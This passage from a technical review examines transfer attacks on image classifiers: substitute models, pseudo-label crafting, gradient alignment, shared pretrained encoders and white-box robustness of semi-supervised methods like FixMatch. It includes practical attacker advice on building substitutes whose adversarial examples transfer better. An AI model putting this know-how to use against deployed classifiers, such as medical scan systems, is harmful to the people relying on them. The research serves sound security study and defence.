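At 1,600 queries, BIM scores 20 points higher than FGSM, and a random start adds another six points. The crafting method can matter more than a large number of labels, since SemiAdv's variant with 200 queries (62.05%) did better than FGSM with 1,600.

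One possible explanation is that SemiAdv's substitute imitates the target, whereas the ImageNet networks were trained independently. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin and colleagues note that training a substitute on the target's answers tends to make adversarial examples transfer well between the two models. If the substitute is a good copy, fitting an image closely to it harms transfer less. BIM's lead over FGSM on CIFAR-10 grew from about 12 points at 100 queries to 21 at 400, as expected if this explanation is right, but then stopped growing. On MNIST the lead was between four and six points at every budget, with no upward trend. The images, networks and possibly the perturbation budgets also differed between the studies, so the explanation remains a guess.

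SemiAdv uses a variant of PGD that returns to the previous image when a step exceeds the perturbation budget, then tries again with a smaller step. Fan and colleagues reason that larger perturbations transfer better, so the attack should use as much of its budget as it can, and that smaller steps let it explore neglected directions. On CIFAR-10, the variant beat ordinary PGD by 1.6 to 3.2 points. On MNIST with 800 queries it was slightly worse, 85.92% against 86.62%, although they describe it as better at equal numbers of queries. They did not compare it with momentum FGSM, which had been a standard transfer method for years.

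### Newer crafting methods

Methods for crafting adversarial examples have improved a great deal since 2017. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected more than a hundred transfer attacks and compared those in each category under the same conditions. For most attacks, they used a ResNet-50 substitute, 1,000 ImageNet-type test images, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tested the attacks on eight ordinary networks and five defended ones.

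The reported averages include the substitute itself, which favors methods that overfit to it. Without it, the average success rates over the other twelve models are 28.7% for FGSM, 21.7% for BIM and 33.1% for momentum FGSM. MEF, the best method that changes only the gradient calculation, reached 75.7%. It searches for an altered image whose whole neighborhood has a high loss, rather than one at a narrow peak.

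Another group of methods transforms the image before each gradient calculation. DIM, an early one, randomly resizes and pads the image so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. It averaged 45.6% without the substitute. OPS, the strongest, combines many transformations with random perturbations and reached 90.4%.

Wang and colleagues found that several gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method that corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby points. They blame unfair comparisons in which researchers tested new attacks only against weak predecessors. SemiAdv's comparison has a similar limitation because the strongest existing method it included was PGD.

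These figures measure how much an attacker can gain from crafting when the substitute is an ordinary ImageNet network, but not how much of that gain would remain with a substitute trained on a few hundred labels. The random transformations might help by keeping the perturbation from relying on the substitute's peculiarities, or the substitute might be too poor for them to help.

### Where the true label enters

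All the formulas above contain y, which most studies set to the true label. Dong and colleagues specify this in their algorithm, and the 2026 benchmark defines y the same way. Gray-box attacks that use shared labels against semi-supervised targets also make adversarial examples with the true label.

SemiAdv also appears to use true labels to craft adversarial examples. Its crafting algorithm takes an image and its label y, which Fan and colleagues define in their problem statement as the image's correct label. However, they also use y for the target model's output when they describe how the substitute learns. The plainer reading is that the attacker trains the substitute without any human labels but knows the correct label of every image to be altered. If so, the reported success rates measure what pseudo-labels contribute to the substitute model, but provide no evidence about using them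 to craft adversarial examples.

An attacker who wants a single picture of a truck misclassified can see that it shows a truck, so it is a small assumption that they know the true label. The assumption is larger when the attacker wants to alter thousands of images automatically or can't interpret them, as with medical scans. That attacker would need pseudo-labels.

The obvious pseudo-label is the class that the substitute predicts. It requires no query and equals the true label whenever the substitute classifies the image correctly. Using the target's prediction instead takes one query per image. That prediction equals the true label for every image the target classifies correctly, and only those images still need an attack.

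### When the pseudo-label is wrong

Suppose an image belongs to class 2, but the substitute gives the three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The pseudo-label is then class 1. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is simply the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the crafting label:

(0.45 − 1, 0.40, 0.15) = (−0.55, 0.40, 0.15)

A step of size one along this gradient lowers the score for class 1 by 0.55 and raises the score for class 2, the true class, by 0.40. The probability of class 2 rises from 0.40 to about 0.58, so the attack corrects the substitute's misclassification. A second step would raise that probability to about 0.76, so a stronger iterative attack makes the problem worse.

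The table compares this step with two alternatives of the same kind:

| Step | Class 1 | Class 2 (true) | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Away from class 1, the pseudo-label | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Away from class 2, the true label | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Toward class 3, the least likely class | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

A real attacker can change only the pixels, which affect all three scores, so an actual attack would not follow these numbers exactly. The error would still be in the same direction, because the image moves mostly toward the next most likely class, which is often the true one.

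The effect of a wrong pseudo-label depends on how the target classifies the original image. If the target classifies it correctly, the perturbation will probably make the target more confident in the correct class, so the attack fails on an image where using the true label might have succeeded. If the target makes the same error as the substitute, the image was already misclassified before the attack. The wrong label then matters little if the success rate includes only images the target originally classified correctly, because this image is excluded. A success rate over the whole test set would fall if the perturbation corrected the target's mistake.

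SemiAdv's agreement figures give a rough upper limit on the number of wasted images, because the substitute can be wrong about an image the target gets right only if the two disagree. If those figures measure agreement image by image, the two disagree on about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images after 1,600 queries and 48% after 100. The actual loss would be smaller, since some of those images would have resisted an attack even with the true label. If success is measured over the whole test set, images that the target misclassified before the attack and classifies correctly after it would add to the loss. Using pseudo-labels to craft adversarial examples is therefore riskiest for an attacker with very few labels, who is also the most likely to need them.

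An attacker with many images to choose from could avoid most of this problem by altering only those with confident pseudo-labels, just as FixMatch keeps only confident pseudo-labels in training. The example image, with a top probability of 0.45, would fall below any strict threshold. But images that the substitute classifies confidently may also be harder to push across the target's decision boundary.

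### Crafting without committing to a label

The last row of the table suggests another way out. The attacker can pull the image toward a class that is almost certainly wrong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used the class with the lowest predicted probability:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

The minus sign lowers the loss for the least likely class y_LL, which raises that class's probability. In the example, this lowers the true class's probability from 0.40 to 0.30, even though the substitute ranked the first two classes in the wrong order. The attacker only needs to be right that the image does not belong to class 3.

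The iterated version of this method fooled the network its examples were made on more than 99% of the time, but the examples transferred badly. Only about 12% of the successful ones also fooled a different Inception network, compared with 39% for BIM. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods overfit to a network's particular parameters. An attacker with a reasonably accurate substitute would probably lose less from an occasional wrong pseudo-label than from such a large drop in transfer.

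Virtual adversarial training offers a method with no hard label at all. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, designed it as a way to train semi-supervised classifiers. It finds the small change to each image that most alters the model's current prediction, and then trains the model to resist that change. The perturbation is

r = argmax D[p(y | x), p(y | x + r)], with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

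where D measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The budget here limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Miyato and colleagues call the labels "virtual" because the model's own probabilities stand in for the unknown truth. The method therefore works on unlabeled images, and an attacker could run the same calculation on a substitute.

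FGSM can't be applied directly to this objective, because the objective's gradient is zero at the original image. The two sets of probabilities are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum, where the slope is zero. In the example, if the attacker uses the full prediction as a soft crafting label, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.45 − 0.45, 0.40 − 0.40, 0.15 − 0.15), which gives no direction to move in. Miyato and colleagues instead start from a small random perturbation and refine it with the power method, a standard procedure that turns a random direction step by step into the one where the output is most sensitive.

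This partly solves the problem of wrong labels. In the example, moving along the most sensitive direction in the logits roughly raises one of classes 1 and 2 and lowers the other. Close to the original image, moving either way along it changes the prediction by nearly the same amount, so the random start largely decides which class gains. The attack therefore has a roughly even chance of pushing toward the true class, whereas an attack with the hard pseudo-label does so every time. When the substitute is confident and correct, its prediction can change greatly only if the true class loses probability, so the method should behave much like an attack with the true label.

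### Label leaking

True labels can also make a defended classifier look stronger than it is. In the same ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues used adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data so that the classifier learns to resist them. When they both trained and tested with FGSM, the classifier got 76.6% of clean images right and 88.7% of adversarial ones at a budget of 8/255, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify.

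They call this label leaking. A single step away from the true label is a simple, predictable transformation, so a classifier that sees many such images in training can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks or methods that don't need the true label. With single steps toward the least likely class in both training and testing, accuracy on adversarial images at the same budget was 73.4%, below the 77.3% on clean images, as expected.

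Kurakin and colleagues advise against testing robustness with FGSM and true labels. They recommend making the adversarial examples with the model's most likely class as the label, or with the divergence used in virtual adversarial training.

Their own comparison of training methods gives less support to using predicted labels as a defense. They trained classifiers on different kinds of one-step adversarial examples and tested most of them with true-label FGSM. At a budget of 16/255, a classifier with no adversarial training scored 36.7%, and one trained on examples crafted with predicted labels scored 40.0%. Classifiers trained on examples crafted toward a random class or the least likely class scored about 72%. Training on true-label FGSM examples gave 83.2%, but label leaking inflated that score. The experiment compares labels used to craft training examples, so it does not show which label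 makes an example transfer better.

A target model can learn to infer the label from true-label perturbations only if it trains on them. FixMatch's distortions don't depend on the image's class, so an ordinary FixMatch target can't learn this shortcut. Virtual adversarial training does use adversarial perturbations, but it generates them without the true label.

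## Why examples made on one model mislead another

The usual explanation for transfer is that two networks trained for the same task respond to small pixel changes in partly the same way. A change that raises one network's loss therefore tends to raise the other's, and calculus gives an estimate of how much.

### One step, two models

Let g be the gradient of the substitute's loss with respect to an image's pixel values, and h the same gradient for the target. FGSM moves each value by ε in the direction of g's sign. For small changes, the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, so each pixel contributes its change multiplied by the target's slope there. The target's loss therefore rises by about

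ΔJ ≈ ε · Σ sign(gᵢ) · hᵢ

An attacker with the target's own gradient h would use sign(h) and gain ε · Σ |hᵢ|, which is the most that any perturbation within the budget can gain under the linear estimate.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, and the loss gradient is g = (0.5, −0.2, −0.4) for the substitute and h = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) for the target. The signs of g are (+, −, −), so a transfer step that changes each value by ε raises the target's loss by ε × (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1), or 0.8ε. A white-box step would raise it by 1.0ε, so the transfer attack achieves 80% of the possible increase. It moves the third value in the wrong direction, but the target's loss hardly depends on that value.

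Researchers usually measure gradient alignment by the cosine of the angle between g and h, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Here the dot product is 0.32 and the lengths are 0.671 and 0.678, so the cosine is about 0.70. The cosine differs from 80% because a sign step uses only the signs of the substitute's slopes, not their sizes. If the budget limited the overall length of the perturbation instead, the best step would follow g, and the fraction of a white-box step's gain it achieved would equal the cosine, about 70%.

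Real networks are much less aligned than this. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of only 0.141 between the slopes of two differently designed networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10. If all the slopes were the same size, a step computed on one network would move only 57% of the pixel values the right way for the other. Still, adversarial examples made on ResNet18 with PGD and a budget of 8/255 fooled VGG16 71.4% of the time.

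The linear estimate suggests how this is possible. A cosine of 0.141 gives the attacker about a seventh of the white-box effect, so a transfer attack with a budget of 8/255 does roughly what a white-box attack would do with a little over 1/255. That is enough if the target's slopes are so steep that a white-box change that small would fool it. A random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

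### Where the linear estimate fails

The slopes change as the image changes. Suppose the target's slope for the first value in the example falls from 0.6 to −0.2 halfway through the step. That value then adds 0.2ε instead of 0.6ε, and the total rise halves from 0.8ε to 0.4ε. The estimate is most reliable for small budgets and for classifiers whose slopes change slowly. Iterative methods recompute the slopes at each step, but only on the substitute, so the alignment at the original image is less useful for predicting how later steps affect the target.

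A perturbation can also raise the target's loss without causing a misclassification. If the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss must rise by about 0.68 to bring that probability down to one half, whereas a rise of 0.04 is enough if the probability starts at 0.52. Two images can therefore have equally well-aligned gradients and still differ in how easily they transfer.

Finally, an attack optimized on a substitute can sometimes do more damage than a white-box attack optimized on the target itself. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found this with some poisoning attacks in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, and they note that earlier work had seen the same with adversarial examples. They attribute this to bumpy losses, where an attacker can get stuck at a poor local maximum that a smoother substitute can help the attacker get past.

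### Steep targets, aligned gradients and unstable substitutes

Demontis and colleagues derived the general form of the linear estimate and used it to identify three quantities that affect transfer. One is the size of the target's input gradients, which for a sign attack is the sum Σ |hᵢ|. It limits the effect of any small perturbation, and the attacker cannot control it. Another is gradient alignment, which determines how close the transfer attack comes to that limit.

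The remaining quantity is the variability of the substitute's loss. Suppose the attacker could train many substitutes, each on a different sample of images from the same source, and compute every substitute's loss J on the same altered image. The variability is the variance of those losses:

V = E[J²] − (E[J])²

If three substitutes give losses of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, V is 1.5. If they give losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, V is about 0.007. The average loss is 2.0 in both cases, but in the first, the attack's apparent success depends heavily on which training images the attacker happened to get. The target has usually trained on a different sample, so an attack that works only for some samples is less likely to transfer.

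The experiments testing this used six kinds of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests, to tell handwritten eights from nines. Each kind had a complex and a simple version, which differed mostly in regularization, the penalties that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each substitute from 5,900 different ones, and the attacker sent no queries.

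The simpler targets had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. The simpler substitutes had losses that varied less between training samples, and their adversarial examples caused more errors on average across the targets. When a substitute's gradients aligned better with the target's, the damage from the transfer attack came closer to that of a white-box attack. A second set of experiments, in which the attacker disguised Android malware by adding up to 30 features to each program, confirmed the main findings.

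Regularization therefore helps whichever side uses it. The paper advises attackers to train a strongly regularized substitute, although this result comes from small models and two-class problems. The advantage may also depend on having enough training data. In a poisoning experiment on face recognition with only 300 training images, simple and complex substitutes transferred about equally well, which the paper attributes to the small training sets. This is weak evidence because poisoning works differently from altering test images, but an attacker with 250 labels shouldn't rely on regularization alone.

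### Smoother and slightly robust substitutes

Making a deep network smoother does not always make the examples built on it transfer better. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget makes a network slightly robust, and examples made on it transfer better than those made on an ordinary network. Training with a large budget makes the network smoother still, but examples made on it transfer worse than those made on the slightly robust network.

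Zhang and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between smoothness and alignment. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which indicates how fast the input gradient can turn as the image changes. A little adversarial training makes a network much smoother and only slightly less aligned with ordinary targets. Further adversarial training adds hardly any smoothness, while alignment keeps falling. They suspect that training on altered images moves the network's gradients away from those of a target trained on normal images.

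They then trained ResNet18 substitutes on CIFAR-10 in many ways and attacked four other architectures with PGD. The success rates below are averages over the four targets.

| How the substitute trained | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55% | 81% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 87% |
| Penalty on steep pixel slopes (Jacobian regularization) | 74% | 94% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 76% | 97% |
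| Both of the last two together | 81% | 98% |
| Blending 10% of training images in pairs (mixup) | 36% | 60% |
| Blending 90% of training images in pairs | 19% | 34% |
| Slightly softened labels (label smoothing) | 35% | 50% |

Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose neighbors also give a low training loss. Networks trained this way were less smooth than those trained with the penalty on pixel slopes, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made on them usually transferred better, because their gradients aligned better with other networks' gradients. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, examples from the penalty-trained networks transferred better. Smoothness helps transfer, but the smoothest substitute isn't always the best one.

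The relative importance of alignment and smoothness also depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between alignment and success was 0.86–0.92 at 4/255, depending on the target, but fell to 0.59–0.82 at 16/255. The correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. This fits the linear account, in which the initial direction matters most over a short distance, but whether it stays a good direction matters more as the distance grows.

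The substitute's accuracy barely correlated with attack success, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept all their substitutes fairly accurate. The result therefore doesn't cover a substitute that misclassifies half its images. Their lower bound on transfer also falls as the substitute's error rate rises.

Other studies also found that slight robustness can help examples transfer, at least when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that these targeted examples, when made on slightly robust convolutional networks, transferred even to transformers and to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The paper's explanation is that slightly robust networks learn features that overlap with those of every other network tested.

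I see no real conflict between this finding and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which concludes that a substitute's robustness is not a significant factor in its success. The paper ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, used representatives from each tenth of the ranking as substitutes, and attacked the other models with nine methods. The correlation between a substitute's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the method. But those substitutes all had defenses, so the comparison leaves out the step from an ordinary network to a slightly robust one. A correlation would also fail to show a benefit that rises and then falls.

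Stopping the substitute's training early can also help. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found better transfer from networks saved partway through training, but only when the networks were not robust. This is easy for an attacker to try, but it is less clear whether it would help with a substitute trained on a few hundred labels, which can memorize its images early and may never learn the task well.

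### The cost of blending images

MixMatch and SemiAdv both train with mixup, which blends images and labels in pairs, so the results on mixup are relevant to them. Mixup lowered the alignment between the ResNet18 substitute and an ordinary VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.035. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that alter the labels (mixup, a cut-and-paste version of it, and label smoothing) reduced alignment much more than cutout, which only blanks out part of the image. With mild cutout, the average success rate at 8/255 was 80%, almost the same as with ordinary training.

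Training a substitute on blended images (mixup) can weaken the attack even when the target was trained the same way, as a semi-supervised target may have been. Against a VGG16 trained with mixup, a mixup substitute had a gradient alignment of 0.160, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary substitute. Yet the mixup substitute's examples fooled a mixup target only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary substitute's. This is hard to explain by alignment alone. Mixup generally made CIFAR-10 substitutes less smooth, so their better starting direction may not have stayed useful over the whole perturbation.

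This is a more direct argument against MixMatch-style substitutes than the small differences Liang and colleagues measured on a commercial service. But it doesn't show that an attacker with few labels would be wrong to use them. Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary substitutes on the full labeled training set, and an attacker who lacks that set may get a much less accurate network without blending.

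FixMatch may be a better choice for training the substitute. It uses hard pseudo-labels and doesn't blend images, and the blanked-out patches in its strong distortions resemble cutout. An attacker could also label the unlabeled images with MixMatch, then train a new substitute on those labels without blending, perhaps with sharpness-aware minimization. Both ideas follow from experiments on fully supervised networks and would need testing when few labels are available.

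### Shared labels and a shared domain

Training the substitute on the target's own labeled images should help an attacker most when there are few of them. Two random samples of 5,900 eights and nines contain much the same information, so a substitute trained on one will resemble a target trained on the other. Demontis and colleagues found their attacks about as effective when they trained the substitute on only 1,180 images, a fifth as many, and shared none of them with the target. But samples of 40 photographs can differ a great deal, as FixMatch's uneven accuracy with very few labels suggests. An attacker who has the target's labeled images avoids this variation.

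The benefit may be smaller, though, because a semi-supervised target also trains on tens of thousands of unlabeled images, and a substitute trained only on the shared labels does not. The better the target's training works, the less its final gradients should depend on which labeled images it started from. Shared labels may then matter less than similar unlabeled images.

The available measurement of alignment with shared data used Wide ResNet-28-8 networks as both substitute and target, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Alignment was noticeably higher when both networks trained on the same dataset, but this doesn't show whether sharing particular labeled images matters. Swapping CIFAR-10 for SVHN replaces animals and vehicles with house numbers, so it changes the images, the classes and the task along with the labeled examples. Lower alignment would be expected even if sharing particular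 labeled images made no difference.

A better test would keep the dataset, the classes and the number of labels fixed, and train one substitute on the target's labeled images and another on a fresh sample of the same size. Repeating this with 40, 250 and 4,000 labels would show whether the benefit of sharing labeled images shrinks as the number of labels grows, as expected. An attacker without access to the target's gradients can run a similar experiment by training several stand-in targets on the shared labels with FixMatch or MixMatch and measuring how well each candidate substitute's gradients align with theirs.

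An attacker can sometimes fool a classifier without having the kind of images it was trained on, but this is unreliable with a standard method. In *CDTA*, Li, Wu and colleagues made adversarial examples on networks trained on a source domain such as ImageNet and tested them on classifiers for other domains. Momentum FGSM, a standard method, succeeded on average 16.8% of the time against four flower classifiers, 18.3% against bird classifiers and 44.7% against food classifiers.

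Their own attack trains the substitute on unlabeled images to represent two distorted versions of the same image similarly. It then alters an image, without needing a label, so that its internal representation moves away from the original's. This raised the average success rate to about 28% on flowers, 82% on birds and 94% on food. The substitute and target therefore don't strictly need to share a domain, but the flower result shows that a good method can't always make up for the difference. The experiment included no substitutes trained on flowers, birds or food, so it doesn't show how much a shared domain would have helped.

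### The same architecture

In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) crafted PGD examples on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on another ResNet18, trained from a different random seed, and on two other architectures. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial accuracy was 35.2% for the second ResNet18, 50.7% for SENet18 and 55.2% for MobileNetV2. At 8/255, the figures were 11.0%, 22.4% and 29.9%. Adversarial accuracy was therefore 11 to 20 points lower at these budgets when the architectures matched, but a match gave the attack no consistent advantage at 1/255.

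This comparison is limited because the results for the other architectures come from single runs, and some networks may be easier to fool than others. Belonging to the same family also doesn't guarantee good transfer. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18 examples fooled a ResNet50 54.3% of the time at 4/255, but a DenseNet121 70.7%. SemiAdv's results with 100 queries suggest that, for an attacker with very few labels, choosing an architecture that learns well from them may matter more than matching the target's.

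### The same pretrained encoder

A trainer with few labels can start from a public network that has learned to recognize general features. The encoder, or feature extractor, turns an image into a list of features, and a small final part, the head, turns those features into classes. If the trainer keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the head, an attacker who downloads the same encoder has most of the target model.

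The chain rule shows why sharing an encoder can align the substitute's and the target's gradients. Let A be the matrix of slopes of the encoder's features with respect to the pixels, and let u and v be the gradients of the substitute's and the target's losses with respect to those features. The gradients with respect to the pixels are then g = Aᵀu for the substitute and h = Aᵀv for the target. Suppose there are two features, each depending on its own pixel, with slopes of 10 and 1. If u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), then u and v are perpendicular, but g = (10, 1) and h = (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

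However, a shared encoder doesn't guarantee success. With v = (−1, 1), the two heads give the first feature weights of opposite sign and the cosine becomes −0.98, so the attack would lower the target's loss. The attacker still needs a direction in feature space that raises the target's loss.

Abdelkader and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the encoder but not the head, the training data or even the number of classes. Their target combined a fixed ImageNet encoder with a new head, a final layer trained on CIFAR-10. They ran each image through the original ImageNet classifier, picked one of the classes it ranked highly, and used PGD to push the image toward that class. The attack didn't use CIFAR-10's classes, so it needed neither a true label nor a pseudo-label for the target's task.

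With a budget of 8/255, the attack raised the target's error by 44 points, from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the encoder. The remaining 22 points or so are a better estimate of the encoder's contribution. Pushing toward likely classes worked better than pushing toward unlikely ones, which is consistent with Kurakin and colleagues' finding that attacks aimed at the least likely class transfer poorly.

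The result is harder to interpret because *Headless Horseman* describes the target as a ResNet50 but says the attack used "the same" ResNet18 encoder. If one of these names is a mistake, the experiment measured transfer through a shared encoder. If the networks did differ, it measured transfer between two different encoders trained on ImageNet, and a shared encoder might make the attack more effective.

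Many trainers also fine-tune the encoder, which changes its weights and should weaken the attacker's advantage. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give some evidence that similar weights help attacks transfer. They saved an adversarially trained network after each of the three epochs (passes through the training data) before the last. Adversarial examples made on these saved versions kept more than 93% of their strength against the final network, and transferred better than examples from networks trained the same way from other random seeds. Fine-tuning for a new task can move the weights much further than a few late epochs do. An attacker who has the shared labels can at least fine-tune a copy of the encoder on them, so that the substitute moves away from the public weights in a similar direction.

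## How semi-supervised training changes the target's vulnerability

Most of the targets in the experiments so far were trained on human labels alone. A classifier trained mainly on pseudo-labels could be easier to fool because some of those labels are wrong, or harder to fool because it was trained on distorted or blended images. White-box attacks are the most direct way to find out, since their results don't depend on the quality of a substitute. Researchers have run few of them on semi-supervised classifiers, and among the studies that varied the number of labels, the one covering the most methods has serious problems.

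### What pseudo-label training could do to a classifier

FixMatch trains a classifier to give the weak and strong versions of an image the same class. This makes it less sensitive to random changes, but not necessarily to the worst possible change. In the earlier made-up example, random changes barely moved the loss, while FGSM changes of the same size raised it sharply. A classifier with those slopes would look stable throughout training, so FixMatch would do little to flatten them. Its strong distortions are often larger than an adversarial perturbation, but they don't depend on the classifier's slopes.

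Virtual adversarial training takes adversarial perturbations into account, so it should provide some real robustness, at least to perturbations of the size used in training. It is also less accurate. *Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization* (Gyawali, Ghimire and Wang, 2020) lists its error on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels as 36.03%, compared with 11.08% for MixMatch. The white-box tests below do not include virtual adversarial training.

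Blending images, as MixMatch does, asks the classifier f to change evenly between any two training images:

f(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) = λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂)

Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are 15 units apart in straight-line distance over all pixel values, and the cat probability falls evenly from 1 to 0 between them. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so moving along this line could lower the cat probability by at most 12 percentage points. But the attacker can move in any direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the blended images lie only on lines between training images.

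Gyawali and colleagues offer a proof that blending makes the classifier smoother in general. Let L be the fastest rate at which the classifier's gradient can change. They show that its departure from a straight line between two images is at most

(λ(1 − λ)L / 2) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖²

and argue that training to reduce the departure therefore controls L. The inequality doesn't support this. A small L guarantees a small departure, but a small departure on some lines doesn't guarantee a small L, because the function can still bend sharply elsewhere. The proof also assumes a convex function, which a neural network generally isn't. Zhang and colleagues' measurements point the other way too, since mixup generally made their supervised CIFAR-10 networks less smooth.

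Wrong pseudo-labels should make a classifier easier to fool. Suppose none of the 25 labeled cat images shows a cat from behind, and the classifier initially labels rear views of cats as dogs. If training reinforces the mistake, those images end up in the dog region, and a small change is enough to move nearby, correctly classified cat images into it. A substitute trained on the same 25 cat images also lacks labeled rear views and may make the same mistake. If it does, a perturbation toward its dog region would also work on the target. This is plausible, but none of the studies here measured whether a substitute and a semi-supervised target share such errors.

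### White-box attacks on four methods

In *Adversarial Attacks on Semi-Supervised Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Tu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Mean Teacher, MixMatch, FixMatch and SNTG. SNTG (smooth neighbors on teacher graphs) gives neighboring images similar predictions and pushes the predictions for other images apart. After training each classifier, they altered all 10,000 test images with FGSM, using perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1.0. The table shows each classifier's accuracy before the attack and under the attack with the largest budget.

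| Method | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher | 70.33% → 57.60% | 75.34% → 50.31% | 83.02% → 29.24% | 89.76% → 25.71% |
| SNTG | 77.94% → 59.76% | 81.17% → 54.79% | 84.46% → 30.62% | 90.09% → 27.16% |
| MixMatch | 88.49% → 70.78% | 89.32% → 61.07% | 89.92% → 31.44% | 92.74% → 29.38% |
| FixMatch | 91.93% → 73.85% | 92.40% → 55.88% | 93.23% → 33.78% | 94.75% → 30.99% |

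Every method does better on clean images and worse on altered ones when it has more labels. FixMatch loses 18 points of accuracy with 250 labels and 64 with 4,000. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised classifiers are more robust to strong attacks when they have fewer labels. They suspect that fewer labels produce a less abrupt decision boundary, but leave this for future work.

Blending doesn't seem to be the cause, since FixMatch doesn't use it and loses almost the same number of points as MixMatch at both ends of the table.

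Wang, Tu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding that supervised classifiers become more robust with more training data. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a supervised classifier with more labels also sees more images, while a semi-supervised one sees roughly the same images however many have labels. The study also includes no supervised CIFAR-10 classifier for comparison.

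The manuscript has no date or venue, but it cites *FixMatch*, so it dates from 2020 or later. The only known copy is on a website, so it appears never to have been published in a journal or at a conference. The CIFAR-10 results include no measure of variation between training runs. The experimental plan also includes classifiers with 2,000 labels, but the results omit them.

### The missing pixel scale

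Wang, Tu and colleagues don't state the scale of their budgets, and the numbers make little sense on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 1.0 would let FGSM turn every pixel value fully dark or fully bright, so the altered image would show only the signs of the gradient. It is hard to see how FixMatch could still classify 73.85% of such images correctly. A budget of 0.1 would be about three times 8/255, but it lowered the same classifier's accuracy by only one point, whereas random noise of just 8/255 raised the target's error by 22 points in Abdelkader and colleagues' experiment.

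The results fit a scale from 0 to 255 much better. A budget of 1.0 would then be one brightness step, or 1/255, and a budget of 0.1 would be a tenth of a step. Serious damage from the first and almost none from the second would be unsurprising. The MixMatch results of Gyawali and colleagues support this reading. Their classifiers lost between 45 and 55 points at a budget of 0.007, which is about 1.8/255 if their scale runs from 0 to 1. Those of Wang, Tu and colleagues lost at most 0.02 points at a nominally larger budget of 0.01.

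This is only an inference, and one experiment in the same manuscript counts against it. Wang, Tu and colleagues also attacked a supervised MNIST classifier with a budget of 0.3, reducing its accuracy to 57.28% under FGSM and 44.60% under momentum FGSM. A change of a third of one brightness step is very unlikely to lower a digit classifier's accuracy that much. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 is a common budget for MNIST, which Papernot and colleagues also used. The software may have scaled the two datasets differently. Either way, nobody can safely compare these budgets with those in other studies.

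### Were the gradients obscured?

A white-box attack can fail because the classifier is robust, or because its gradients don't help the attacker find an effective perturbation. For example, if a classifier is so confident that the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in floating-point arithmetic, the gradient of the loss can be zero. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, although a small perturbation might still fool the classifier. Uninformative gradients in the target offer little protection against a transfer attack, because the attacker computes gradients on the substitute.

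An iterative attack that hardly beats a single-step one is a common warning sign. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested several attacks on classifiers trained with 500 labels, using a perturbation budget of 0.3. Single-step FGSM left FixMatch with 86.75% accuracy, and iterative PGD with up to 100 steps left it with 84.93%. For MixMatch, the figures were 82.07% and 81.75%.

Whether this is suspicious depends on the scale of the 0.3 budget, which is missing. If it is measured in brightness steps, the loss is nearly linear over that range, so FGSM is close to the best attack and more iterations should add little. If it is on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD should have brought accuracy close to zero, and the result would suggest obscured gradients or a faulty attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, also tested, avoids the rounding problem because it works with the gaps between class scores. Its version with a per-pixel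 budget left FixMatch with 82.92% accuracy, two points lower than PGD did, so rounding probably wasn't hiding much vulnerability.

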